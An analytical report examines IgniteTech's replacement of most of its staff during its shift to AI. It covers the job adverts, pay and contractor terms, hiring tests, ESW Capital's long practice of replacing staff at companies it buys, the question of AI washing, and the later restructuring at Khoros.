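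Programmers seem to give different reasons. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a survey of 481 programmers, 84% of whom used at least one AI tool. The main reasons for avoiding AI were lack of trust, company policy and the tools' poor understanding of context. The last of these was also the IgniteTech engineers' complaint. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cite a late-2025 survey of more than 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that developers' trust in AI was falling even though they remained willing to use it.

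*The most useful thing a leader can do right now* (Kobie, 2026) reported on a survey by Culture Amp, which sells employee survey software. The survey found that workers were eager for AI tools but unsure of the business goal behind them. Such uncertainty may have been part of the trouble at IgniteTech in 2023, when the company was setting assignments before it had taught the basics. But every department had that problem, so it does not explain why engineers objected more than marketers.

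Fear for jobs doesn't explain the difference very well either. Marketers had as much reason as programmers to worry about software that writes, and refusing to use AI was the surest way to lose one's job at IgniteTech. How well the tools suited each group's work is a better explanation. A chatbot in 2023 could draft a passable sales email from general knowledge, and a salesperson could quickly correct it. Repairing an old product required facts that existed only in its code or in an engineer's head, and a small mistake could break a customer's system. Both groups may have been accurately describing what AI did for their own work.

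Joshua Wöhle, chief executive of the AI training company Mindstone, offered Lichtenberg another explanation. He compared the technology industry to the boy who cried wolf, because it had promised that blockchain and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) would change everything, and they didn't. "You can't really blame them," he said of workers who now doubt the claims about AI. He added that people tend to try AI on their existing way of working, find that it doesn't fit and decide that it is overhyped, but that the large gains come from changing how they work.

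The first part of this fits engineers especially well, because employers would have asked them to build things with blockchain. The second part is less fair to them. A company that promises to maintain a product for as long as one customer needs it can't freely change the work to suit the tool, and somebody still has to understand the old code. Wöhle prefers Ikea's retraining of staff to Klarna's cuts in customer service, but also said that it can be "kinder" to dismiss people who resist, given the pace of change. If their doubts come from earlier hype, though, a tool that works could change their minds without any dismissals.

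## How the replacements were hired and the company reorganised

After trying for a year to win its staff over to AI, IgniteTech looked for people who were already convinced. Vaughan said on AI First with Adam and Andy that the company put "AI innovation specialist" in front of every function it recruited for, from finance to customer success. He wanted finance applicants, for example, to understand from the title that they would be doing "AI work in the finance domain" rather than finance.

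In What's Up with Tech?'s *How Ignite Tech is Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Future*, a mid-2025 podcast interview, he said it was "literally everybody's title". The job adverts are less uniform. They come from Crossover, the company that recruits remote workers around the world for IgniteTech's owner, ESW Capital. Crossover used the title on its own site for posts in finance, sales, marketing and software engineering, but it also advertised for a "senior AI customer service specialist", and outside job boards often used plainer names. New staff may still have received the title once they joined.

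### What the adverts asked for

The earliest dated advert, Crossover's *Lead Data Engineer, IgniteTech (Remote)*, closed to applicants in Nepal on 18 May 2024, which fits IgniteTech's account that it built its new team in that quarter. Despite its title, the job is in finance, and much of its text also appears in the finance advert on Crossover's own site. Crossover's *AI Specialist, IgniteTech (Remote)* (2024) appeared in Canada that September, and Crossover's *AI Marketing Executive, IgniteTech (Remote)* (2025) appeared in Italy the following January. Crossover's *AI Specialist*, for software engineers, still seemed to be open in March 2026. The adverts are therefore good evidence of whom IgniteTech wanted from spring 2024 onwards, but weak evidence about anyone it hired in 2023.

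If Crossover numbers its job posts in order, it created four of them at about the same time and was still recruiting for some two years later. The Nepal advert is number 5261, and a senior sales post in Bangalore, which Crossover had online by June 2026, is 5266. IgniteTech's undated advert for a software engineer in Toronto is 5269, and Crossover's *AI Specialist, IgniteTech (Remote)*, online in the United Arab Emirates by April 2026, is 5270. Recruiting for that long fits Vaughan's statement that the company is growing, but it would also fit a steady loss of new hires.

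A large part of each job is building software to do the department's routine work. The finance specialist automates back-office tasks and builds reporting dashboards. Crossover's sales specialist makes tools that score leads, forecast sales and draft quotes, and uses AI in everyday selling. The marketing specialist, according to Crossover, automates campaigns and the sorting of customers into groups. The three adverts are undated, and each asks for two years' experience in the field.

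Applicants for the sales and marketing posts must be able to automate workflows and build custom versions of ChatGPT. Crossover considers it "insufficient" to have used language models only for research, learning, brainstorming or writing. More than half of IgniteTech's old staff were still using very basic methods in December 2023, so most of them would probably not have qualified.

Crossover's job advert for an *AI Innovation Specialist*, in the version for software engineers, was online by May 2025. Under the heading "AI-First Mindset", it asks people not to apply if their instinct is to write code first and then check or improve it with AI. That request would have discouraged Vaughan's engineer with 15 years in the same code, given his working habits. The job requires only one year of professional experience.

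Some of the adverts rule out the work that IgniteTech's business mainly depends on. Crossover's general version of the post excludes "routine maintenance of legacy systems". This undated advert was probably written in early 2024, because it treats GPT-4 Vision and Amazon CodeWhisperer as state of the art. Crossover's *Senior AI Innovation Specialist* excludes routine debugging and any ordinary programming without AI. It mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI to other software that Anthropic released in November 2024, so it must have been written after that release. Somebody still had to maintain the old products. It may have been the staff who stayed, people hired through other adverts, or the new engineers, since the May 2025 advert mentions using AI for repeated bug fixes.

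### Pay and contracts

Most of the posts pay $60,000 a year and the senior ones $100,000. A junior post, Crossover's *AI Innovation Analyst*, pays $30,000, and a management post, Crossover's *Digital Marketing Manager, IgniteTech (Remote)*, pays $200,000. Crossover bases the annual figure on 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so $30 an hour becomes $60,000.

| Hourly rate | Pay a year | Posts and dates of the adverts |
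|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30,000 | Finance analyst (undated) |
| $30 | $60,000 | Finance (May 2024); AI specialist in Canada (September 2024); software engineering (online by May 2025, March 2026 and April 2026); sales, marketing and general posts (undated) |
| $50 | $100,000 | Marketing (January 2025); senior software engineering (after November 2024); sales (online by June 2026) |
| $100 | $200,000 | Digital marketing manager (about mid-2024) |

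The rate is the same in every country. Crossover says that more than half of its new hires double or triple their previous pay, which is more plausible in Kathmandu, where local pay is low, than in Toronto. A single worldwide rate will tend to attract the strongest applicants from low-pay places. IgniteTech has not published what it paid the people who left, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new team was cheaper.

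The adverts for Nepal, Toronto, Bangalore and the Emirates describe the work as full-time and long-term, but require new hires to sign on as independent contractors with Crossover rather than IgniteTech. Contractors usually lack an employee's benefits and protection against dismissal. According to Crossover's *What are the employee benefits?*, they receive only the stated pay and cover their own taxes, equipment, holidays and health insurance.

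Crossover's *Leave Of Absence Policy* gives salaried employees open-ended paid leave with their manager's approval, while contractors can usually arrange unpaid time off. The 50 weeks in the formula therefore allow for two unpaid weeks a year, and a contractor on $30 an hour loses $1,200 for each further week off.

The analyst post is unusual because it offers training. Crossover promises that the new hire will take part in AI Mondays and feel after a year as if they had earned a master's degree in generative AI. Either the Mondays continued in some form after the first quarter of 2024 or the advert dates from about then. Applicants still need "advanced" skill with AI before they start.

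### The tests

Applicants answer screening questions in a chat, then take a 15-minute cognitive aptitude test with 50 questions on words, numbers and shapes. The average score is 24. Crossover usually requires at least 35, which it says is higher than the scores of about 85% of test-takers. Anyone who fails must normally wait six months to try again.

Candidates who pass then take short skill tests from Crossover, followed by a "real work assessment", a sample of the job that can take 3, 5 or 15 hours. Software removes the weakest fifth of submissions, and human specialists grade the rest against a published list of criteria. An interview with the hiring manager follows.

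Before any offer, applicants repeat the aptitude test while an examiner from Crossover checks their identity and watches them through two cameras. They may not use AI, even for a job in which they will be expected to use it for nearly everything. The rule makes sense, since the test is supposed to measure the person. (An older version of the process, shown on the engineering and finance adverts, had an English test and no supervised retest among its listed steps.)

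Crossover says about 99% of applicants fail. At that rate, a company needs about 20,000 applicants to hire 200 people. IgniteTech could find that many only by recruiting worldwide, and it could still fill its jobs after turning away almost everyone who had doubts about AI.

### How to interview for belief

IgniteTech lists "belief over skill" among the pillars of its corporate vision, although it says on the same page that belief matters "as much as" technical skill. Vaughan judged belief himself, interviewing every new hire to see whether they suited the company, according to *Should enterprise organizations hire a Head of AI?*, an undated article by Section, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

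Vaughan told the hosts of AI First with Adam and Andy that his test question for applicants is always "what's on your AI tool belt?" Many say they mostly use ChatGPT. He looks for more depth than that and some awareness of what else is available.

This is a better question than asking people whether they believe in AI, because an applicant has to know something to answer it well. But it measures experience and curiosity more than belief, so a sceptic who had tried six tools and found four useless could give an excellent answer.

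The new team therefore differed from the old one in several ways. Its members had high aptitude scores, had already built things with AI, and had asked to work at a company that was all about AI. They also arrived when the tools were better than in 2023. If they did better work, belief may have had little to do with it, so their success doesn't show that belief was "the differentiator", as Vaughan concluded.

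### The AI organisation

Vaughan hired Thibault Bridel-Bertomeu as senior vice president of product and then made him chief AI officer. Bridel-Bertomeu has a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics and, according to Khoros, had co-founded a company that makes engineering software for the aerospace industry. Lichtenberg wrote that every division of IgniteTech came to report to the AI organisation, and that Vaughan said this prevented duplicated work.

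Vaughan's own description on the podcast is less drastic. An employee in finance still reported to the chief financial officer, who decided what needed doing. The employee then took the task to the AI group and worked out how to do it. If the group had already built a suitable tool, it handed it over and helped the employee get started. He said the group would, for example, help a new salesperson analyse transcripts of customers' earlier calls, which got the person up to speed in two days instead of two weeks.

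This sounds more like a strong internal help desk than a new chain of command. The group also built products for customers, so its members could reuse what they learned. Departments no longer had to wait for the group to build everything, and Vaughan said salespeople were making their own small applications.

By May 2026, Section was reporting that the head of AI Vaughan hired in 2024 had left for another employer, and that Vaughan had decided not to fill the post. Section does not name the person. Bridel-Bertomeu joined in 2024, but Khoros' website has also listed him as chief AI officer, so it is not certain that he is the one who left.

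Vaughan said he left the post empty because too much work was going to one person and because the title "made it sound like AI was only one person's job". He had praised central control in 2025 for preventing duplication, but within a year or so he had run into its usual drawback. Section's author, Michael Domanic, thinks that Vaughan now does the job himself and that few other chief executives would have the time. Domanic is Section's own head of AI, so he has a stake in the question, but his point is fair, since Vaughan runs three companies.

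Vaughan told Lichtenberg in early 2026 that the company had also stopped using its monthly all-company meetings to review goals and metrics: "Now teams demo what they built." Demonstrations spread ideas quickly and make it hard to pretend to be using AI. But they favour work that looks good on a screen, and a support engineer who spends the month keeping a large customer's system from failing has nothing to demonstrate.

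### What the 75% measures

IgniteTech tracks how much its staff use AI, and does so for every team, according to Section. Vaughan said on AI First with Adam and Andy that everybody in the company "is using AI 75% of the time". A few months earlier, on What's Up with Tech?, he had called 75% the average for the whole organisation. In that episode's written summary, this became 75% of employees using AI in their daily work.

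These are very different claims. In a company of 100 people who work eight hours a day, 75% of employees use AI daily if 75 of them each spend five minutes asking a chatbot one question, a total of about six hours. If everyone uses AI for three quarters of the day, the total is 600 hours. Vaughan's own words are closer to the second meaning, and the summary is probably a mistake.

Vaughan's version is also hard to interpret, because he has not explained what counts as use or whether the 75% refers to hours, tasks or something else. Software can easily count logins or prompts, but the share of someone's working time that involves AI is much harder to record. For example, an engineer may leave a coding tool running for an hour while reading a document.

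Neither figure measures output. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial would have scored higher for AI use on the tasks where AI slowed them down. Staff who know their AI use is being counted may also use it where it doesn't help, particularly at a company that has replaced people for using it too little. Vaughan said that his staff use AI because they want to, and that the tracking shows whether the company is giving them the right tools and support. The tracking is useful for that, because a manager who sees that a team hardly uses AI has a reason to ask why.

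### What a company gains and risks by hiring believers

The main gain from hiring people who already like AI is time. They will try a new tool the week it comes out and put up with its faults long enough to learn what it is good for. That is very valuable when the tools are improving as fast as they have since 2024. Vaughan said that a year after the hiring began he no longer had to convince anyone, and compared his staff to builders who would never go back from a power screwdriver to an ordinary one.

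The company loses some knowledge of its products by replacing so many staff. Suppose it has 20 old products, with five different people who know each one, and 80 of those 100 people leave. If the departures are random, the chance that all five experts on a given product leave is about one in three, so about six of the products would have nobody left who knows them.

These numbers are invented, and a careful company would keep at least one expert on each product. It could also have departing staff write down what they know, and at IgniteTech the old and new staff did overlap for a while. But Vaughan said technical staff resisted most, so the losses may have been heaviest among the people who knew the code. He has not said whether he made exceptions for people whose knowledge the company could not replace. Coding tools are now much better at explaining unfamiliar code, which reduces the damage,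 but they can't recover the reasons code was written a certain way if nobody wrote them down.

The other risk is that people stop reporting faults. A team of enthusiasts is more likely to overestimate how much time AI saves, as METR's programmers did, and less likely to include a colleague who insists on timing the work. Enthusiasts can still notice faults, however. Someone who uses five AI tools every day knows better than most where they fail, and Section reports that Vaughan argues with the AI every day about its standards.

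Staff are probably influenced more by what they have seen happen to others than by their own beliefs. They know that IgniteTech replaced most of their predecessors and that Vaughan remembers the engineers' complaints about AI as resistance. Contractors who pay for their own health insurance have good reason not to complain. Vaughan could reduce the risk that staff keep problems to themselves by asking for failures as well as successes at the monthly demonstrations, and by publishing error rates and customer complaints internally alongside the figures for AI use. He has not said whether he does either.

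## Whether AI or the owner's usual practice explains the replacements

IgniteTech's owner, ESW Capital, was replacing the staff of companies it bought long before generative AI. This suggests that IgniteTech would eventually have replaced most of the people it replaced in 2023 and 2024 anyway, and that AI was just a better reason to cite. If so, other employers can learn very little from Vaughan's story about resistance to AI and belief in it.

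### How ESW staffs the companies it buys

Joe Liemandt dropped out of Stanford to found the software company Trilogy in 1989 and started ESW in 2001. According to an August 2025 profile of Liemandt in the business magazine Colossus, ESW cheaply bought software companies that had stopped growing after the dot-com crash but still had customers who paid every year. It stopped seeking new customers, cut staff and research, and put in managers from Trilogy. It also collected tax relief on the companies' past losses. ESW has since bought hundreds of companies.

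Liemandt laid off the American employees, bought them out or asked them to leave voluntarily, and hired contractors abroad who got no bonuses or shares. ESW and Trilogy recruited in India, Ukraine, Venezuela and China, and Liemandt later set up Crossover to do the recruiting. The contractors must install WorkSmart, a program that takes screenshots every few minutes and records mouse clicks and keystrokes. It grew out of Trilogy's practice of recording overseas workers' screens to prevent fraud.

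Forbes investigated this system in 2018, called it a "global software sweatshop" and reported that the contractors earned $15 to $50 an hour. Colossus is more sympathetic, and argues that the lack of benefits hardly matters to a contractor in Venezuela who earns a worldwide rate in dollars. The same rate is much less attractive to an experienced programmer in the United States, which helps explain why the staff of a newly bought American company rarely lasted.

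At 2,000 hours a year, the 2018 hourly rates come to between $30,000 and $100,000. Nearly all the AI jobs that IgniteTech has advertised since 2024 pay within that range, so it seems to have used ESW's existing pay scale for the new job titles.

IgniteTech describes the method more gently. Its website says the companies ESW buys are often "trapped" by "technology, market or even talent misconfigurations", and that it restructures them for profitability. IgniteTech does not define "talent misconfigurations", but the phrase presumably means having the wrong staff.

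### Ignite, Jive and Influitive

An ESW company had bought IgniteTech itself, and Ignite's former chief executive told Forbes that after the purchase "they let most go" of the staff. Mergr's *Versata Enterprises Acquires Ignite Technologies* dates the purchase, by ESW's Versata, to 1 June 2013. Ignite was then a firm in Frisco, Texas, that sold software for distributing digital files within large organisations. A later IgniteTech press release, *Trilogy SalesBUILDER and Versata BRMS Added to Ignite Technologies’ Solution Sets*, describes the company as "reinvented on the heels of a senior management change in 2013" and doesn't mention the staff.

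So the AI programme was at least the second time the company parted with most of its staff. Vaughan does not appear to have been there for the first. The Org's *Eric Vaughan* lists him as Ignite's chief operating officer from 2017 to 2020, before he became chief executive. By early 2023 he had spent about six years in senior jobs at an ESW company.

Jive is the best documented case. ESW agreed to buy it in May 2017 for $462 million, and Nicastro (2017), in *Jive Software Acquired by ESW Capital for $462M*, put its workforce at 595. According to Daly, in *Jive talk leads to a deal*, the price was low. Net of Jive's cash, ESW paid about 1.7 times annual revenue, while other buyers taking software companies private had paid at least 2.3 times. Jive was growing by less than 10% a year and losing a few customers. A buyer that expects little growth has to make most of its return by cutting costs,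 and most of a software company's costs are staff.

Forbes reported that nearly all of the 250 people in Jive's office in Portland, Oregon, left. A March 2018 local news story, The Columbian's *Jive Software’s Portland location to be closed*, supports this. A former employee who had recently visited the office said no more than a few dozen people remained. Aurea, the ESW company that had taken over Jive, planned to close the office when the lease ended that September and would not say how many people still worked there.

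Some of them may not have been dismissed. The Columbian reports only that many employees left after the sale, and Aurea had sold part of Jive to Lithium Technologies, which may have taken some staff with it. But a large office nearly emptied within a year, about as fast as the turnover at IgniteTech, and generative AI had nothing to do with it.

Influitive sold software that helps companies get their satisfied customers to recommend them. Jigsaw, another ESW company, announced on 21 December, probably in 2023, that it had bought the business. In *What To Do Next About Your Customer Advocacy Platform*, Forrester, a research firm that advises Influitive's customers, described ESW as known for a "profitability playbook of cost-cutting, offshoring, and reconsidering business models and pricing". Forrester added that layoffs at Influitive "arrived quickly", but didn't say how many people lost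 their jobs. In a later article, *How Customer Marketers Piece Together A Customer Advocacy Tech Stack*, it wrote that the disruption had frustrated customers but had also spurred innovation among suppliers.

Forrester does not report that ESW gave AI as the reason for the layoffs. If the purchase was in 2023, the layoffs came within weeks of the self-assessments IgniteTech used to rank its staff. That would mean ESW was still using its usual method elsewhere in the group while Vaughan was running his AI programme.

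### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means attributing staff cuts or replacements to AI when they were made for other reasons. Vaughan's harshest named critic seems to be Wilkins, who wrote in *CEO Boasts That He Laid Off 80 Percent of His Staff* that "the guy with all the power hides his greed behind a noble cause". But Wilkins does not mention ESW or use the term AI washing, and he accepts that Vaughan replaced people for lacking enthusiasm about AI. He says that profits have reportedly risen, but supporting a charge of greed also requires figures for what the old and new staff cost, and he gives none. Only anonymous online commenters seem to have made the fuller charge that AI was a cover for ESW's usual switch to cheap contractors.

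ESW has been replacing the staff of its companies for two decades, and had already done so at Ignite. According to Colossus, Liemandt prefers high turnover among contractors who are easy to hire and dismiss. It sums up part of his outlook as paying the best performers well and replacing the rest. In the 1990s, Trilogy continuously ranked its recruits during a 100-day training course. Liemandt's father had worked for Jack Welch at General Electric, and Welch offered Liemandt help after his father died. Ranking staff and replacing those at the bottom was therefore an old habit at ESW that did not depend on any discovery about AI.

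In 2023 and 2024 IgniteTech again replaced most of its staff. It recruited through Crossover, at pay rates in line with the old scale, and described the result as a change of culture. It was also starting to sell AI products, and a story about a company that gave up everything for AI advertises them better than one about contractor turnover.

On this view, Vaughan could sincerely believe in AI and still have found it natural to replace staff because he had long worked in a system that does so. A chief executive with the same beliefs, but with permanent employees and a works council, might have kept training staff.

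The suspicion has some general support. Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 were directly tied to productivity gains from AI, but that many companies talk about AI efficiency anyway, partly because investors like to hear about it. This is a good reason to check any such story, but it is little evidence about IgniteTech, because the replacements happened earlier and Vaughan never said that AI had made the jobs unnecessary. IgniteTech also has no public shareholders to impress, although it does have customers and job applicants.

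### The case for Vaughan's account

The timing doesn't fit ESW's usual pattern, in which people left soon after a purchase, as they did at Ignite, Jive and Influitive. The AI replacements came ten years after ESW bought Ignite, when there was no new owner and no American office left to close. IgniteTech kept buying products, so some staff may have arrived more recently, but they would have to make up most of the workforce to explain the 80% figure. Jive joined IgniteTech in May 2023, presumably from Aurea, but most of its Portland staff had already left five years earlier.

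The training is also hard to explain if the aim was only to save money. ESW doesn't seem to need a year of preparation before it dismisses staff. A company that had already decided to replace its employees would have had little reason to set up AI Mondays and teach people to write prompts.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the training cost little compared with what a pay cut could save. In the earlier example of 100 people on $100,000 each, the Mondays and the learning allowance cost $600,000. If the company then replaced 80 of them with people paid $3.75 an hour less, it would recover that money within a year. If it paid the replacements $30 an hour instead of $50, it would save $3.2 million a year and recover the money in about ten weeks. So the cost of the training doesn't rule out that the company wanted to save money. The content of the training does count in Vaughan's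 favour, since the company would not have needed any training just to cut costs.

Stoller reported Vaughan as saying that he would have started with the replacements. That weakens the defence, because without the training, the programme would look a lot like what ESW did at Jive.

IgniteTech was probably already profitable before the replacements, because ESW had owned it for a decade and runs its companies for profit. Lichtenberg wrote that it "remained strong" financially, but the only margin Vaughan disclosed was for 2024, after the replacements. Vaughan's defenders can also cite the earlier profits as a sign that he wasn't trying to cut costs, but owners of profitable companies usually still want lower costs, especially ESW, whose whole method is to earn high margins from products that no longer grow.

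Liemandt's behaviour is some evidence that people in the group really believed in AI. He told Colossus that when generative AI arrived he left his managers to run Trilogy and went to work at a private school in Austin. He has since taken $1 billion out of Trilogy and ESW, partly to build AI teaching software at the school. Someone who invests on that scale probably isn't using AI as a pretext. The withdrawals could also have put pressure on ESW's companies to produce more cash, but no public evidence connects them with staffing at IgniteTech or shows that Liemandt ordered or approved Vaughan's programme.

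### Who worked at IgniteTech in 2022

Vaughan's best defence depends on who the old staff were. If they were American employees with salaries and health insurance, the AI programme could have been ESW's usual switch to contractors around the world, presented as something new. If they were already such contractors, the company had made most of the savings from that switch before ChatGPT existed.

The company was remote. An anonymous worker called it "a true, legitimate work from anywhere experience" in Glassdoor's *Fully Remote Work from Anywhere in a Fast Paced, Technology Environment* (2018). IgniteTech's blog post *Going All In on Remote in 2021*, from late 2020, stated that the company "has and always will be 100% remote" and that geography did not limit whom it could hire. An older, undated IgniteTech careers page said that all positions were remote and that Crossover handled all applications.

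Remote staff can still be employees, and can all live in Texas, so their contracts matter more. On another careers page, IgniteTech states that "All positions are full-time, long-term and independent contractors" and that it tracks their hours. The page is undated, but it refers to more than 32 years of experience at ESW, which counts its history from 1988. This suggests the page dates from 2020 or 2021.

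Glassdoor's *Review from Recent Joinee* (2022) confirms this from a worker's perspective. A finance analyst who had been at IgniteTech for a month posted it that February, about a year before the AI programme began. "Understand that you are not an employee here," the analyst warned, adding that the company tracked every minute and gave no paid holidays. The analyst gave IgniteTech five stars out of five, so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

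The terms seem to have been much the same after the replacements. Glassdoor's *Challenging Environment with Significant Drawbacks* (2024), posted that June, complained that the company did not hire people based in the United States and that taxes, transfer charges and currency conversion took about half of the advertised pay. A year later, Glassdoor's *Salaries are misleading, company is paranoid. Worst employer by a MILE* (2025) objected to mandatory software that tracks mouse movements and takes screenshots. Both reviewers were angry and may not be fair judges of the management, but their accounts of contracts and monitoring agree with the contented analyst's from 2022.

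Many of the people who left, perhaps most, were therefore very likely already remote contractors. This seriously weakens the charge that the AI programme was a disguised move to cheap labour abroad, because ESW had probably made that move at Ignite years earlier.

The careers page describes only the jobs on offer at the time, so people who had been there longer could have been on better terms. The most likely exceptions are managers, salespeople who visited customers, and staff who joined when the company bought their product. One analyst's contract is also a small sample, and the review doesn't give the analyst's pay or country. A company can also save money by replacing a contractor paid $50 with one paid $30.

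The contractor terms make it less likely that IgniteTech replaced people to save money, but they also made replacing staff much easier. A company that has to give long notice and pay compensation to 80% of its staff will think harder about whether another quarter of training might work. IgniteTech probably faced much lower costs, and it had a sister company that was constantly recruiting worldwide. Even if AI was Vaughan's real reason, ESW's system probably explains much of how far he went.

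The most plausible explanation is therefore a mixture of the two. Vaughan's belief in AI explains why the replacements came in 2023 and 2024 and why the company chose people who were keen on AI. ESW's usual practice explains why management treated a slow response to training as grounds for replacing most of the workforce. It is much less plausible that the programme was only a pretext, given the training and the contracts already in place.

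### Records that would settle it

IgniteTech's yearly turnover before 2023 would be the most useful evidence. A business that prefers easily replaceable contractors may lose many of them every year. If half of IgniteTech's staff normally left within 12 months, about 58 of every 100 would have gone anyway during the roughly 15-month programme, and AI would account for only about 22 of the 80 departures. If only a tenth normally left each year, AI would account for most of the 80. Vaughan has never said which rate is closer to the company's actual turnover.

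Comparing the pay of the people who left with that of their replacements would test whether the motive was to save money. The useful comparison is between two people doing the same job, because average pay across the company could fall if it hired more junior people or rise if it hired more engineers. For example, a finance analyst's post in the AI adverts paid $15 an hour. The charge against Vaughan would look much stronger if the analyst who joined in early 2022 earned $30, but if that analyst also earned $15, replacing them would have saved nothing on pay.

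The locations and contract types of the people who left and those who replaced them would show whether the owner was still replacing any employees with contractors abroad. If most of the people who left were contractors in the same countries as the new hires, the charge that AI was a cover for moving jobs abroad is wrong. If many were employees in the United States or Europe whose jobs went to contractors elsewhere, the charge is at least partly right, whatever Vaughan believed about AI.

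Turnover at other ESW companies over the same months would also be a useful check. If a sister company without an AI programme also replaced most of its staff in 2023 and 2024, IgniteTech's programme can't have made much difference. If turnover there was normal, something unusual happened at IgniteTech.

Crossover probably has most of this information already, since it recruits the contractors, signs their contracts and logs their hours. IgniteTech was willing to let Fortune see its headcount figures, and it could publish yearly turnover and average pay for each type of job without identifying anyone.

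## How the method was repeated at Khoros

Vaughan took charge of a second workforce two years after he started the AI programme at IgniteTech. IgniteTech (2025) announced on 27 May that it had bought Khoros, which had 2,000 business customers, including a third of the Fortune 100.

In the announcement, IgniteTech gave an assurance that the new AI features would work alongside humans rather than replace them. It was referring to customers' employees, the community managers and service agents who use the software, and promised nothing in that passage about jobs at Khoros.

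### The first four weeks

In a post for the company on Khoros' customer forum, CoryD wrote that it had finished "a full operating reset" in four weeks (*IgniteTech acquired Khoros to rebuild it. Here’s what that looks like*).

Managers held hundreds of one-to-one conversations with employees around the world, and everybody got an answer about their job at the same time. Some left with severance pay. Others took temporary transition roles to pass on what they knew, with a bonus pool to reward them. The company encouraged this group to look for other work while still under contract. It also paid for every employee to use INTOO, a firm that helps people find new jobs. Crossover began recruiting on the first day, and some of the new hires had already started work when the post appeared.

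CoryD does not mention anyone who kept a permanent job. Some people may have, but the company offered the job-hunting service to all employees "regardless of role", which suggests it expected most to go. It also invited former staff to apply for the new jobs, for which they would presumably have had to pass Crossover's tests.

The company wrote this account to calm worried customers. It is good evidence for the order of events and for the departure of many staff, since the company had no reason to invent either, but weaker evidence that the process felt as clear and considerate as CoryD makes it sound.

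| Step | IgniteTech, 2023 and 2024 | Khoros, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Prizes and courses, then a quarter of AI Mondays | None described |
| Judging the staff | Participation scores, self-assessments and a ranking | One-to-one conversations, with no criteria given |
| Departures | Three rounds over about a year | Decisions for everyone within four weeks, with some people staying on temporarily |
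| Help for those leaving | Unclear | Severance, transition bonuses and job-hunting help |
| Hiring | Under way by February 2024 | From the first day |

The transition roles improved on 2023 in one respect, by giving the company a planned way to keep knowledge of the products. But staff at Khoros don't seem to have had a chance to learn AI before the company decided about their jobs. Vaughan said in Aspen that he would have started with the replacements, which is roughly what he had done at Khoros a year earlier.

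Khoros's losses may explain the difference as well as Vaughan's change of mind does. Khoros management wrote in "One year in, straight from us", a 2026 message to customers, that the business had been "losing millions" and that making it profitable "took painful decisions". A buyer has less time to train people at a company that loses money every month. Neither the message nor CoryD's post blames the staff for refusing to use AI.

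### "More than 150 companies"

After describing the departures and the hiring, CoryD added, "That's the model we've used to rebuild more than 150 companies." The "we" must include ESW's other businesses, since Vaughan's biography lists only about 50 deals of all kinds. Vaughan used a lower number a month later, in a press release reprinted in AdTech Today's *IgniteTech Launches Next Phase for Khoros, Centered on AI and Customer Leadership*, where he spoke of the "operating discipline" that had transformed "dozens" of software companies.

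Staff could have resisted generative AI during the roughly 126 weeks between the start of 2023 and the purchase of Khoros. To rebuild 150 companies in that time, the group would have had to finish more than one a week, and even dozens would have been hard to fit in. It must have rebuilt most of them before ChatGPT existed, as ESW did with Jive.

In the post, the company therefore confirms that its practice of replacing staff did not begin with resistance to AI. At Khoros it set up the hiring before it could have learned much about employees' views on AI. The one-to-one conversations might have included questions about AI, as Vaughan later recommended on AI First with Adam and Andy, but a few weeks of interviews are very different from a year of training that people turned down.

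The word "model" might mean just recruiting through Crossover, and the figure of 150 is a boast in a piece of public relations. The post also doesn't settle why IgniteTech replaced its own staff in 2023 and 2024. AI did affect whom the company hired at Khoros, since CoryD wrote that the company was looking for people who suited an "AI-first structure".

### How many people left

The only official number is 116. LayoffTracker's *Khoros LLC* reproduces a notice that Khoros filed in Texas on 18 June 2025, 22 days after IgniteTech announced the purchase. It covers 116 employees in Austin who were to lose their jobs on 19 August. (American employers have to file such a notice before a mass layoff under a federal law called the WARN Act.)

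The legal filing is the best evidence about the departures, because a company has little reason to exaggerate in one. But it covers one city, and Khoros had staff in several countries. If each of the "hundreds" of conversations was with a different person, the workforce was at least 200. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the turnover was as high as IgniteTech's 80%.

Strauss Borrelli's *Khoros WARN Act Investigation* also gives the figure of 116, but apparently from the same filing, so it is not independent confirmation. Strauss Borrelli is a law firm looking for clients, and its "investigation" is an invitation to former employees to get in touch. The firm is looking into whether Khoros gave the required 60 days' notice. The dates in the filing are 62 days apart, so Khoros complied if employees got their notices on the day it filed and stayed on the payroll until August.

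The change in customer support was more like automation. Kayako, which sells AI software for help desks, published a case study saying that the Khoros support team shrank from 67 people to 34 after switching to its product. According to Kayako, the software resolved about half of all tickets in its first week, and Khoros "didn't hire more people". If this is right, Khoros left about half of its support jobs unfilled, whereas Vaughan says IgniteTech's total headcount hardly changed.

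Kayako has an obvious interest in saying so. It may also have ties to the buyer, because the customers who praise it in its *How Khoros Cut Support Spend by $450K* include executives at Trilogy and Aurea, two companies in ESW's group. The 67 and 34 also count software seats, which a company can give up because people have already gone. Kayako's figures fit that order of events, since the backlog at the first level of support rose from 657 tickets to 1,363 in two weeks in about mid-2025, before the new software arrived. A sudden loss of experienced staff would have that effect, though the backlog had been climbing for 20 weeks and probably began to climb before the purchase.

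### What customers complained about

Customers on Khoros' forum were angry about losing people they knew. AngeloAntoline, whom one customer identified as IgniteTech's marketing chief, joined the discussion to deny that AI had written CoryD's post. The customer replied that this was the least of IgniteTech's worries. The customer wrote that very few people understand community software well, and that those who knew "every nuance, quirk, and duplicated account" problem "were just let go from your team".

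BenN, the senior vice president responsible for Khoros Communities and Jive, tried to reassure them. He said that acquisitions always disrupt software releases and that more fixes were coming within weeks. He also conceded that Jive had been "gutted and neglected for a long time, something we are now suffering for", promised not to repeat this at Khoros, and signed off "Written without AI". He didn't say who had neglected Jive, but ESW had owned it since 2017, which makes this a rare admission from inside the group that running an old product cheaply can cost more later.

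A customer thanked BenN but said the reply had come a couple of months late. The customer complained about the "massive layoffs", the lost knowledge, a badly designed new support-case system, and account managers who admitted they knew nothing about the products. In July another customer on the Khoros forum pointed out that questions from a webinar weeks earlier were still unanswered, and doubted that adding AI features amounted to the promised "rebuild".

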